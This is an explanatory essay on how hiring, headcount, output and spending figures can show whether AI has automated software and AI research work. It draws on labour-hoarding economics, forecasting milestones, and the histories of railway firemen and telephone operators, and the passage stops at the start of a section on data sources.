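# How to tell from hiring, output and spending whether AI has automated research and software work

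## What would it mean for AI to have automated research or software work?

Artificial intelligence (AI) automates research and software work when it takes over tasks that people used to do, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing results. It can take over some of the tasks in a job or all of them. Since 2024 the companies that build the most capable AI models, and many ordinary software firms, have announced that AI writes a large and rising share of their code. The model builders also say that their models now help to develop the next ones. Economists follow these announcements for what they imply about jobs, and researchers who study AI risk follow them because AI that could do AI research without people might speed up its own development. Outsiders rarely see the work itself, but they can see, with some delay, how many people a company employs, what it produces and what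 it spends.

Output and hiring figures can seem to contradict each other. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stated in its stock-market filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Its staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 that month, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). The headcount covers all employees, but Anthropic was looking for programmers too. When its product chief said in 2026 that Claude wrote nearly all of the internal code, a user of X pointed to more than 100 openings for developers on the company's jobs page. Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, replied that someone has to prompt the Claudes, talk to customers,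 coordinate with other teams and decide what to build next, according to The Hans India's *As AI Writes Anthropic's Code, Engineers Redefine Their Role*. Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* reports a stronger claim from the finance chief, Krishna Rao, that Anthropic had hired a lot more people because Claude makes its staff more productive.

Cherny and Rao may well be right, but a company whose engineers had little left to do could report the same figures and give the same answer. Anthropic also sells the product it credits with writing the code. To judge whether they are right, we need to know what programmers and researchers do and what it would mean for that work to be automated.

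### What the work consists of

AI research and development (R&D) is a cycle, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides into four stages: researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue, design experiments, run them, and analyse the results, which suggest new ideas. Designing an experiment includes writing and debugging a lot of code, as well as collecting data. Running one can be as simple as starting a program, but a large training run uses many machines, and people watch it for signs of failure and step in when something goes wrong.

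Most leading AI companies divide this work between research scientists and research engineers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) describes scientists as forming hypotheses, choosing among research ideas, allocating computing power and interpreting unexpected results. Engineers write code, find bugs, keep experiments from crashing and build datasets. When Toner, Beers and colleagues met with AI company staff in July 2025, AI was helping most with engineering. One participant was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

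Ordinary software development resembles the engineering half of this work, plus a lot of discussion. Besides writing code, engineers plan products, decide on a system's architecture, find out what customers want, and review code before it goes live. The claim that "AI writes 90% of the code" covers only the writing. It doesn't cover who chose what to write or how long people spent checking it.

### Capability, use, output and need

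Four different claims hide behind the word "automated", and evidence for one often passes for evidence of another.

Tests measure what AI *can* do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes successfully 50% of the time. *Automating AI Research*, a May 2026 issue of the newsletter Import AI, reports estimates from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That is extraordinary progress, but it was measured on tasks that a tester can define and score.

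The share of code written by AI measures how much people use AI, which is a separate matter from whether AI has automated the work. The same is true of the hours AI agents work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the hours worked by interactive AI agents at the company outnumbered employees' hours six to one. Usage figures are hard to compare between companies. Google put its share of AI-generated code at 75% and Microsoft's chief executive put his company's at 20 to 30%, but Thubron warns that some firms count new code, others count shipped code, and others count any work done with AI assistance. Anthropic did not define "contribution" in its filing, as Infobae noted, and did not disclose how much of the code goes into production without human changes.

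Another measure is how much output AI adds, which can be small even when AI is heavily used or scores well on tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, the company's benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations. Yet Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that the economic effects of AI remained muted in early 2026. Toner and colleagues cite a study in which AI tools slowed some developers down.

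The last claim is that people are no longer needed, meaning the work would still get done if they left. A company can have excellent models, use them heavily and see a real gain in output, yet still need every one of its engineers.

Much writing on the subject does not separate AI that assists researchers from AI that replaces them, sometimes on purpose. Import AI describes AI as able to "automate a major component" of AI research and, in the same sentence, as making the people who do that research faster. Chan and colleagues apply the term automation to any use of AI to carry out parts of the research cycle, from suggesting hypotheses to running all of it. Toner and colleagues apply it more broadly, to any use of AI that accelerates AI research. They deliberately do not separate assistance from replacement, because real workflows mix the two. That is reasonable for tracking progress, but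 deciding whether a company still needs its staff requires the distinction.

People also measure automation at different levels, which adds to the confusion. *Four views of AI automation* distinguishes four: the model, measured by the tasks it can do alone; the researcher, by productivity on core tasks; the company, by the pace of the whole laboratory; and the economy, by figures such as GDP. The post lists no public studies at the company level, where the question of staffing arises.

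### Replacement, complement and marginal product

One way economists describe how much a firm needs a worker is the worker's *marginal product*, which is the output the firm would lose if that worker left and everything else stayed the same. For example, if a firm with ten programmers ships 100 features a year and would ship 90 with nine, the marginal product of a programmer is ten features a year.

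Now suppose the firm adopts AI and output doubles to 200 features. If each programmer directs a group of AI agents that can do nothing without direction, nine programmers would ship 180 features. The marginal product has risen from 10 to 20, and AI is a *complement* to the staff, meaning an input that makes another input more valuable. If the agents instead mostly run themselves, nine programmers would ship 199 features, and the firm would still ship 190 with no programmers at all. The marginal product has dropped to 1, and AI is a *replacement* (economists also say substitute), meaning it does the work in place of people.

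Before any programmer leaves, the two versions look identical. In both, ten programmers produce 200 features, or 20 per programmer, and AI may write 90% of the code. Output per programmer is an average, so it doesn't measure how much the tenth programmer adds.

In a third version, perhaps closer to real engineering teams, two programmers are enough to direct and check all of the agents. A staff of two would ship 198 features, but a staff of zero would ship none. Losing any one of the ten programmers would barely reduce output, and eight of them are redundant, but the group as a whole is as necessary as ever. So anyone who claims that "the engineers are no longer needed" has to specify whether they mean one of them, most of them, or all of them.

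### The removal definition

The example suggests defining work as automated to the extent that the firm could maintain its output without its staff. If it ships 200 features with its staff and would ship 190 without them, the work is 95% automated. If it would ship none without them, the work is not automated at all, regardless of how much of the code AI wrote.

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra uses a definition of this kind. In her predictions for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she counted AI research as (nearly) fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its technical progress would slow by less than 25%. She called the threshold arbitrary, and gave it a 10% chance of being met by the end of the year. A later post on Planned Obsolescence replaced the single threshold with three milestones:

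- *Adequacy*: without people, output falls by less than 100%. The machines can limp along alone.
- *Parity*: losing the AI would slow progress more than losing all the people would.
- *Supremacy*: output goes up when the people leave, because they have become a drag.

Cotra applies each milestone both to AI research and to the production of AI systems, including chips, factories and power plants, which makes six milestones in all. She uses farming to show why one has to consider the effect of removing the people as well as the machines. Yields would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machines, and by 100% without people, because tractors can't farm on their own. These losses add up to far more than 100% because machines and people complement each other, so most of the output depends on both. A huge contribution from machines is therefore no evidence that people contribute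 little.

In the later post, Cotra judged, though she was not sure, that AI research had not reached adequacy, and that agents left to themselves would get stuck and bring progress to a halt within weeks. She added that the moment it did reach adequacy would be hard to notice, because no company would bother to hand its research over to AI that could only just do it.

Another forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, uses a milestone called the Automated Coder. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes this as AI that can do all of a project's coding and replace its whole coding staff. Under the weaker working definition in a footnote, the AI, using 5% of the company's compute (its computing power), must advance the project as fast as human coders would without any AI. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) instead defines the milestone as the point when a company would rather lay off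 all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

This is Cotra's parity, confined to coding. It compares the effect of removing people with the effect of removing AI, and does not require output to hold up in either case. The AI Futures Project's mid-2026 update gives one forecaster's median estimates of how much AI speeds up coding at the leading companies: about 2 times at the time of the update, and about 20 times when the Automated Coder milestone is reached. If those estimates are right, people and AI together would then code at 20 times the speed of people alone, while AI alone, by the working definition, only has to match people alone. Dismissing the engineers on the day the milestone arrived would therefore cut the speed of coding from 20 to 1, a loss of 95%. So a company could truthfully announce an Automated Coder while its engineers were worth more to it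 than ever. The 20 is a rough guess, and coding speed is not the same as research progress, but the direction of the result does not depend on the exact figure.

So two of these milestones, Cotra's 25% threshold and supremacy, imply that the staff have become unnecessary, but adequacy, parity and the Automated Coder do not.

Any removal definition also needs to specify a period and a measure of output, which people tend to leave out. A software company that lost all its engineers tonight would still collect subscriptions next month, and its revenue might hold up for a year even though product development had stopped. Cotra avoids this problem by using "technical progress", though that is harder to measure than sales.

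### Counting tasks instead

The usual alternative is to list the tasks in a job and count how many AI does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) borrows this method from O\*NET, the US government database of occupations. Epoch's researchers found O\*NET's own entries too vague for the purpose (for example, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software"), so they listed more than sixty tasks of AI research in six categories. They rated each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement). A 3 means AI does large chunks of the task under close direction, while a 4 means it completes most of the task from a general request and a person supervises and approves.

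A task list can be completed without removing any workers, which is a major practical advantage, and it shows where people are still doing the work. But the share of tasks AI does is not the share of output that would remain without those people. If AI does 59 of 60 tasks but no experiment can go ahead without the last one, AI does 98% of the tasks, yet output would fall to zero if the people left.

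Even with everybody in place, the unautomated remainder sets a limit on the gain. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the working time by a factor *s*, and the rest stays as it was, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Even if AI finishes its part instantly, the work as a whole can become at most ten times as fast when *p* is 90%, and at most twice as fast when *p* is 50%.

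The mismatch can also run the other way. AI might do every task worse than a person, so that a sensible company delegates none of them, yet still make slow and wasteful progress alone. That would be adequacy with a task share of zero. The list of tasks may also change. Epoch AI researchers note that new tasks may appear and that others, such as writing a memo for colleagues, may become pointless once AI systems do the research. The AI Futures Project connects the two approaches in its model, where the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve and reaches 100% at some finite level of capability. The Automated Coder arrives when AI can do all of these tasks alone. This is a modelling assumption, and nobody has observed it happening.

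### Four situations that can look alike

In these terms, a company that reports heavy use of AI may be in any of four situations, and an outsider is trying to find out which. The numbers for each situation come from the firm of ten programmers.

| Situation | Programmers | Features a year | Lost if one programmer leaves | Still shipped if all leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 10 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
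| A. AI is used but changes little | 10 | 102 | about 10 | 0 |
| B. AI complements staff | 10 | 200 | 20 | 0 |
| C. Staff are redundant but retained | 10 | 200 | 1 | 190 |
| D. Staff are replaced and shed | 2 | 192 | 1 | 190 |

Headcount is the easiest of these columns to observe, but it is the same in A, B and C. Good output figures would distinguish A from the other two, but not B from C, because those rows differ only in the last two columns, which describe things that have not happened. In C the firm keeps people it could do without, perhaps because dismissals are costly or because nobody has yet reorganised the firm.

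Growth in headcount does not show which situation a company is in either. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times its level in the last quarter of 2024, according to Business Standard. A company growing that fast would hire in situation A to keep up, and in situation B because each recruit adds more than before. It might well hire in situation C too, out of habit or for work unrelated to code.

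Falling headcount is better evidence, but it can also happen in cases other than D. Suppose that AI is a pure complement, as in B, and that customers want only 100 features a year. Five programmers can now supply them, so the firm lets the other five go. It cut staff because its sales were limited, and it needs the remaining five as much as it ever needed the original ten.

Real companies will also be in several of these situations at once. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior technical positions have made up a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring, while human attention has become the bottleneck for what its agents produce. That could be something like situation D for one kind of work and B for another, while the total keeps rising.

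### Why experts read the same evidence differently

More data would help less than one might hope, judging by a July 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University held the workshop behind closed doors over a day and a half, with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Those with strong views expected either rapid progress towards full automation and very advanced AI, or slower progress and an early plateau. Toner and colleagues found that the two groups kept talking past each other because they had different models of research in mind, and they outline four such models in their report.

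In the "explosion" model, AI takes over a growing fraction of the work, and each gain helps remove the next bottleneck, until people have nothing left to do. The "fizzle" model begins the same way, but the research yields too little to keep the gains compounding, so capabilities level off even though the work is highly automated. In the Amdahl's law model, some activities are never automated and hold back everything else. In the "expanding pie" model, each time AI takes over a task, researchers discover that further progress requires a new contribution that only people can make.

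Optimists and sceptics can each fit the same evidence to their own view. In 2025 AI models still struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Sceptics took this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while optimists blamed the software tools around the model and expected the problem to disappear soon. The two sides also disagree about what a rising share of automated tasks means. Optimists expect the rise to continue, but sceptics answer that the tasks easiest to specify and check are automated first, so fast progress through them only brings forward the point where progress stalls.

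If AI writes nearly all of a company's code and its staff has grown fivefold, the hiring is not evidence for any one of the three views over the others. On the expanding-pie view, the company is in situation B and will stay there, because its engineers have moved on to work that did not exist before. On the Amdahl view, it is also in B, with people concentrated at the bottlenecks. Someone who holds the explosion model can accept all these facts and regard B as a stage on the way to C and D.

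Toner and colleagues suggest that if researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, that is some evidence that people will continue to have a place in research. They consider employment figures less useful, because in the scenarios where AI takes over quickly, a company could sideline its researchers before its hiring and firing changed at all. Payroll data would then show situation C only after it was over.

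## Why would a company keep staff whose work AI can do?

Situation C, in which a firm keeps people it could do without, is familiar from recessions. When sales fall, firms usually cut staff by less than they cut output, so output per worker drops. They keep more workers than current production needs because dismissing and rehiring them is costly. Economists call this *labour hoarding*, and have studied it since the early 1960s and estimated how many surplus workers firms keep. The comparison with AI has limits, because recessions end and AI presumably won't go away.

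### Hiring costs and surplus labour

The basic theory comes from Walter Oi's 1962 article *Labor as a Quasi-Fixed Factor*. As Biddle (2014) recounts in *The Genealogy of the Labor Hoarding Concept*, Oi treated the cost of recruiting and training a worker as an investment. A firm hires people only if it expects the value of their marginal product to cover their wage plus a yearly share of that investment. Once it has hired them, that money is already spent, so the firm gains by keeping them as long as the value they add exceeds their wage.

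Suppose a firm pays each engineer $200,000 a year and spends $100,000 to recruit and train each one, a cost it spreads over four years. The firm will hire engineers who add at least $225,000 a year in value and keep those who add at least $200,000. If AI lowers what an engineer adds from $225,000 to $210,000, the firm stops hiring but keeps the engineers it has.

The range in which a firm neither hires nor fires is widest for staff who are expensive to recruit and train. Oi tested this with data from four American industries for 1928 to 1931, using wages as a stand-in for those costs. Employment generally fell less in the better-paid occupations.

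Arthur Okun found a related pattern across the American economy. In his 1962 paper on potential output, each extra percentage point of unemployment went with about 3% less output, when one might have expected a loss nearer 1%. Shorter hours and people who stopped looking for work explain part of the gap, but employers were also keeping workers they didn't have enough work for. Biddle notes that Okun allowed for technological causes as well. A plant running below capacity may need almost as many workers as one at full capacity, so the workers it keeps may not be surplus.

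Fay and Medoff (1985), in *Labor and output over the business cycle*, measured surplus labor directly by surveying managers of American manufacturing plants. They asked how far paid blue-collar hours had fallen below normal in the worst quarter of the plant's latest slump, and how far they would have fallen if the plant had kept only the hours technically necessary for its actual output. The typical plant paid for 8% more hours than its output required. Workers spent about half of those extra hours on other useful work, which left about 4% as hoarded labor.

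This survey was a removal test by questionnaire, so it relies on managers knowing the minimum labor they needed and admitting to it. But Fair (1984), in *Excess Labor and the Business Cycle*, reached a similar estimate from national data. He assumed that firms had no surplus labor in the quarters when output per paid hour peaked, and drew straight lines between the peaks to estimate how many hours each quarter's output required. Paid hours exceeded the requirement by 4.5% at the end of 1980 and 5.5% in early 1982, the two slumps that managers in the survey could have had in mind. Fair thought these figures were consistent with the survey's 8%, because a single plant's worst quarter is usually worse than the economy's.

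Fair also estimated that firms shed about 14% of their excess workers each quarter, other things being equal. At that rate half the excess is gone in four to five quarters.

The plants hoarded about one hour in 25, which is small next to the firm in which eight programmers out of ten were redundant. If AI had made most of a company's engineers redundant, hoarding on this scale could account for only a small share of those it kept. Engineers cost more to replace than machine operators, so a software company might hoard more labor, but it would have to hoard far more than the plants did to account for the rest.

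### Other reasons to keep people

A company may keep surplus engineers because it isn't sure the AI will prove reliable. If a senior engineer, again on $200,000, now adds only $50,000, delaying their dismissal by a year costs a net $150,000. If the AI proves unreliable and the company needs the engineer after all, the delay has saved it perhaps $50,000 in severance pay and $250,000 in recruitment, training and lost time. If the AI works, the company still pays the severance, a year later. The delay is worthwhile only if the company thinks the chance of needing the engineer again is more than 50%. That might be a reasonable guess in the first months of a new system, but it gets harder to defend after a couple of years of good results.

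Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) offers an explanation for why a company might keep staff it doesn't need. It describes a company as a coalition of people with different aims, including shareholders, managers and employees. *Organisational slack* is whatever the members receive beyond what it takes to keep them in the coalition, and surplus staff are one form of it. A manager with a large team has more standing and often more pay, and little reason to report that half the team is idle. The company doesn't search hard for savings while profits are good, so when profits fall it finds some it could have made years earlier.

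Firms hoard workers most at the bottom of a slump, while they wait for orders to return, but they accumulate slack in a boom. Conditions at a fast-growing AI company therefore favor slack.

Companies can also hoard workers during booms, if workers are scarce. Biddle quotes a 1944 account of American war manufacturers who hired more people than they needed as "manpower insurance" against future orders and high turnover. An AI company might likewise keep researchers partly to keep them from a rival. That makes sense for the few who know how the company trains its models, but much less sense for one programmer among a thousand, because the rival can hire someone equivalent elsewhere.

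Layoffs also unsettle the remaining staff, whom the company needs to make the AI work. But concern about morale may deter layoffs less than one would expect. American employers interviewed for Truman Bewley's *Why Wages Don't Fall during a Recession* (1999) said they preferred layoffs to pay cuts, because employees aggrieved by a pay cut remain at the company.

Keeping people may not preserve their morale. Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, models workers who care about the difference their own work makes. That difference shrinks when a machine could do the task, even if nobody ever uses the machine. Employers must then pay more to fill the same job if wages can adjust, while current staff bear the loss if an existing contract fixes their wage. Contracts can also restrict dismissal, as they did on the American railways.

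*AI's Impact on Labor and Hiring* (Athreya, 2026) describes surveys by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in which firms reported very few layoffs due to AI and overwhelmingly planned to retrain workers rather than fire them. These plans don't show why firms keep their staff, because a company would retrain people it was reluctant to lose for any of the reasons above, as well as people who had become more useful.

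### The bottleneck explanation

AI may have made the staff more valuable, whereas all the motives so far assume it has made them less so. If AI takes over some tasks and the remaining ones become the bottleneck, the people who do those remaining tasks are worth more than before, and it makes sense for a company to keep them.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model jobs in which the qualities of the tasks multiply. (The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although the rest of the machine worked.) Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the algebra. A worker has *h* hours and divides them equally among *n* tasks. The quality of each task is the time spent on it multiplied by the worker's productivity *a*, so

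output = (*ah*/*n*)^*n*.

If the firm hands *k* of the tasks to machines of quality θ, the worker spreads the same hours over the remaining *n* − *k*, and

output = θ^*k* × (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))^(*n* − *k*).

When machines take over some of a worker's tasks, the worker does the remaining ones better, which Imas calls the focus effect. This can raise output even if the machines are somewhat worse at their tasks than the worker was.

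For example, before AI, an engineer might split a 40-hour week equally among four tasks. If *a* is 1, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, so output is 10 × 10 × 10 × 10, or 10,000. If machines could do all four tasks, a firm could either let them do so or keep the engineer full-time on one task.

| Machine quality | Output with the engineer | Output without | What the engineer adds |
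| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No machines | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 20 | 320,000 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| 30 | 1,080,000 | 810,000 | 270,000 |
| 40 | 2,560,000 | 2,560,000 | 0 |

At quality 10, the machines do every task as well as the engineer used to. AI can therefore do the engineer's work, yet the engineer adds three times as much as before. The engineer's contribution keeps growing until the machines reach quality 30, then drops to nothing at 40. At quality 30, where the engineer adds the most, the work is already 75% automated by the removal definition, since 810,000 of 1,080,000 would remain without the engineer. A reader commenting on Imas's essay drew much the same conclusion, that workers in jobs like this become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value.

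The numbers exaggerate the effect, because an engineer who spends 40 hours reviewing code instead of 10 probably doesn't review it four times as well. The table also leaves out the cost of the machines. The result depends on treating output as the product of how well each task is done. Imas finds that plausible for most real work, since a program that only partly works is not much use, but a job made up of separable tasks shrinks as machines take them over. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that measures of *AI exposure*, which score how much of an occupation's work AI could do, overstate displacement when tasks are complements.

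A company may want fewer engineers even if each one becomes more valuable, like the firm whose customers wanted only 100 features a year. According to Imas, a firm tends to need more workers if a 10% price cut raises its sales by more than 10%, and fewer if sales rise by less than that.

The effect on staff also depends on which tasks AI automates. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that automating an occupation's simpler tasks raises wages by making the remaining expertise more valuable, but shuts out less expert workers. Automating the hardest tasks leaves work that more people can do. So if AI automates routine coding but not system design, senior engineers would probably gain and beginners would probably struggle to enter the field.

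A rise in pay fits the bottleneck explanation better than the hoarding one, because a company has no obvious reason to pay more for people it is hoarding. But it doesn't settle the matter, because in Gans's model a replaceable job can also become more expensive to fill if it becomes less satisfying.

### How fast a company shrinks when it stops hiring

A company that wants fewer engineers can cut their number without dismissing anyone, by not replacing those who leave. If a company has 1,000 engineers, loses 10% of them a year and is growing by 10% a year, it hires 200 in a year, 100 to replace those who leave and 100 to grow. If it stops hiring, annual hires drop from 200 to zero immediately, but it still has 900 engineers after one year and about 590 after five (1,000 × 0.9^5).

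The table compares this with milder policies, assuming newcomers and veterans are equally likely to leave. The *replacement hiring rate* is hires divided by departures, and the group shrinks when it is below one.

| Policy | Hires in year 1 | Replacement hiring rate | Staff after 1 year | Staff after 5 years | Share hired in those 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth continues at 10% | 200 | 2 | 1,100 | 1,611 | 63% |
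| Growth ends | 100 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 41% |
| Half of leavers replaced | 50 | 0.5 | 950 | 774 | 24% |
| No hiring | 0 | 0 | 900 | 590 | 0% |

Hiring changes long before headcount does, so it is the more sensitive measure. But hiring also halves, from 200 to 100, when growth ends for ordinary reasons, so a company whose hiring has dropped by half may not have replaced anyone with AI. A replacement hiring rate below one does show that the group is shrinking, although falling sales could be the reason.

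The last column shows why a hiring freeze makes a workforce older. After five years without hiring, every engineer has at least five years' service. The end of growth again has a similar but milder effect.

A hiring freeze shrinks a company more slowly when other employers have also stopped hiring, because fewer people quit when there are fewer jobs to move to. If only 5% left each year, a company that started with 1,000 engineers and hired nobody would still have 774 after five years.

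### Firemen on diesel locomotives

American railways kept firemen on diesel locomotives under union agreements that included the National Diesel Agreement of 1950. A fireman's main job on a steam locomotive had been to tend the fire, which a diesel doesn't have. The surplus of firemen was publicly disputed.

In November 1959 the railways demanded the right to decide when a freight or yard diesel needed a fireman. They estimated that all the work rules they objected to wasted more than $500 million a year, according to okthepk.ca's *The Diesel Firemen Issue on the Railroads*. After two strikes and a Royal Commission, the Canadian union had already accepted the principle that diesels did not need firemen.

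The two sides agreed to a presidential commission with five members from management, five from labour and five neutrals. After thirteen months of study, the commission essentially considered firemen unnecessary except on passenger trains, The Harvard Crimson (1963) reported. Its one reservation, according to the D.C. Circuit in *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R* (1969), was that no yard engine should run without a fireman until it had a working dead-man control, a device that stops the engine if the driver lets go. Firemen therefore still served as a safeguard, but a cheap device could take over that task too.

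Despite this finding, the commission recommended eliminating more than 40,000 firemen's jobs gradually, according to Time's *Railroads*. Most were to go through attrition, with benefits for the junior men who would have to leave. Congress imposed arbitration in 1963, and the arbitrators found almost all of 33,000 freight and yard firemen "not necessary", but Time reported that the arbitrators also wanted a gradual phase-out. The two totals come from different bodies, so the difference between them doesn't measure a decline. The railways and the union were still in court in January 1970, when the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided *Bangor and Aroostook Railroad v. Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen* (1970).

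In a phase-out of this kind, few new people come in, the most junior leave first, and the rest stay until they retire, so the workforce gets smaller and older. Before the phase-out, headcount depended on the agreements and on how many trains ran. An outsider could not have inferred from it whether the trains needed firemen, which the commission determined by studying the work.

### Telephone operators

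The American telephone company AT&T took even longer, mostly for different reasons. In 1889, Almon Strowger invented mechanical switching, which connects calls without an operator. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) describes how AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and converted its last exchange in 1978. The company knew of the technology early on, had plenty of capital and made its own equipment.

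Early automatic telephone switches weren't good enough to replace operators. In AT&T's pilot tests in the early 1900s, they neither saved much money nor gave better service than operators. By 1917 they could compete with operators in large cities, and AT&T's engineers expected them to reduce the need for operators by 70 to 80%.

The rest of the business was also built around operators, who timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped confused callers. Callers asked for an exchange by name, which a dial with only numbers did not allow, so AT&T began printing letters next to the numbers. Customers had to learn to dial, and regulators had to approve new prices. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that automating even one narrow task is difficult when so many others depend on it.

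That explains the first thirty years better than the next sixty. For the later period, Feigenbaum and Gross point to the size of local markets. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of subscribers, and a city with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion. Machines therefore saved a great deal in big cities but very little in small towns, and the last manual exchange served an island of about 2,000 people.

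A company may keep staff whose work AI can do simply because the AI is still too expensive for that particular use. Most of the operators still at manual switchboards in, say, 1930 kept their jobs for a similar reason. A machine could do their work, but in a small town it cost more than it saved. They were not surplus workers whom AT&T was hoarding, and they hadn't become a bottleneck.

National headcount didn't show what was happening in the cities that switched to dial telephones, because the network was growing faster than machines were replacing operators. Census figures in the paper imply that the telephone industry had about 140,000 operators in 1920. It had nearly 190,000 in 1930, by which time 32% of AT&T's telephones had dials.

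Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities before and after they switched to dial service with similar cities that had not switched. In the cities that switched, the number of operators fell abruptly, by nearly 50%. Total telephone employment fell by only about 30%, because the companies hired more clerks and mechanics. *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024) found that the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80%. Older operators lost fewer jobs, so the average age rose. Long-distance, information and emergency calls still needed operators, preferably experienced ones.

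Hiring must have changed drastically as well. According to internal memos, turnover among operators was as high as 40% a year, so an exchange with 100 operators could need to hire 40 a year to keep its numbers steady. Preparing an exchange for the switch took two or three years. At that turnover, an exchange that stopped hiring three years before the switch would have had only 22 of its 100 operators left when it happened, a reduction as large as the engineers' forecast. But somebody had to work the switchboard until the last night, so exchanges used a transitional workforce in the final months.

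High turnover did not protect every operator. Ten years later, women who had been operators in the cities that switched were more likely than similar women elsewhere to be out of work or in a lower-paid occupation. The next generation of young women found other jobs, often as secretaries or in food service, and their employment rate did not fall.

The firemen grew older as a group because of seniority rules, and the operators did because the remaining calls were harder. An ageing workforce therefore shows that fewer young people are coming in, but not why.

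### Do automated jobs disappear in recessions?

In an ordinary company, the next recession may determine when jobs are cut, as an arbitration award did for the firemen and a switchover date did for the operators. In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020), Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu studied American occupations made up mainly of routine tasks, which machines and software can most easily take over. Employment in these occupations has been shrinking for decades, but they found that essentially all of the loss happened in economic downturns. The jobs did not come back after recent recessions, which they argue is why total employment recovered so slowly.

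This is consistent with Cyert and March's idea of slack. Technology makes people redundant gradually, and companies act on it when profits fall. Reorganising is also cheaper in a slump because it loses the company fewer sales. Tunguz (2026), an investor in software companies, predicts the same for AI. He argues that companies will leave posts unfilled until missing a quarterly target or pressure from the board forces them to restructure, and that five years of change will then happen in one quarter. His example is the payments company Block, which cut 40% of its workforce, but one company is weak evidence for a general pattern.

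Jaimovich and Siu's explanation is disputed. Christopher Foote and Richard Ryan, in *Labor-Market Polarization over the Business Cycle* (2015), pointed out that middle-skill workers have always lost more jobs in recessions, partly because many work in volatile industries such as construction and manufacturing. Builders who lose their jobs because construction has stopped, for example, have not been replaced by automation.

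Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels raised a different objection in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (2017). If technology caused jobless recoveries, other rich countries that adopted the same technology should have had them too. Graetz and Michaels examined 71 recessions in 17 countries and found that employment had not recovered more slowly after the recent ones, even in industries with a lot of routine work. The cause may therefore be particular to the United States, perhaps how easily employers there can dismiss people.

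By contrast, Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn found in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2018) that employers in the American cities worst hit by the 2008 recession raised the skill requirements in their job advertisements more than employers elsewhere. Their requirements were still higher in 2015, and the same cities had also invested more in equipment. These changes look like lasting reorganisation, which a temporary shortage of customers would not explain.

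If Jaimovich and Siu are even partly right, steady headcount during a boom is weak evidence that AI has made nobody redundant. Layoffs in a slump are also weak evidence that AI has replaced workers, since companies lay people off in slumps anyway. Whether a company rehires once its sales recover is better evidence, but it takes time to appear. Biddle cites a 1936 newspaper column in which Walter Lippmann noticed that recovery had begun well before re-employment, because firms first found more work for the men they had kept on. A year without rehiring is therefore consistent with hoarding. At the rate Fair estimated, less than 5% of the original surplus would be left after five years, so hoarding could hardly explain why a company whose sales had risen every year still hadn't rehired by then.

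## What do hiring, employment and layoff figures show about software work?

Software hiring in the United States has slumped since 2022. Employers hired heavily during the pandemic, then the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Figures from Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, imply that the site carried about 63% as many job ads for software developers in February 2025 as in February 2020. The number has since partly recovered, mostly for experienced developers. Measuring how much of the decline AI caused requires separating its effect from those of higher interest rates and the end of the hiring boom, which both arrived in the same year as ChatGPT.

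Situations A to D, described earlier, should produce different hiring, employment and layoff figures. The table shows what to expect in each situation at a company with steady sales. Separations are departures of every kind, including quits, retirements and dismissals.

| Situation | Hiring | Separations | Pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. AI changes little | Steady | Steady | Steady |
| B. AI complements staff | Up if customers want more output, otherwise down | Steady | Up |
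| C. Staff are redundant but retained | Down sharply | Few dismissals | Flat |
| D. Staff are replaced and shed | Down, and stays down | More dismissals, unless attrition is enough | Flat or down |

A company that relies on attrition can move from C to D without dismissing anyone, so low hiring with few dismissals fits both.

### What each kind of record misses

The debate about AI and junior programmers is largely about people who are hard to find in any major data source, such as a 23-year-old who finishes a computer science degree, finds no programming job and works in a café.

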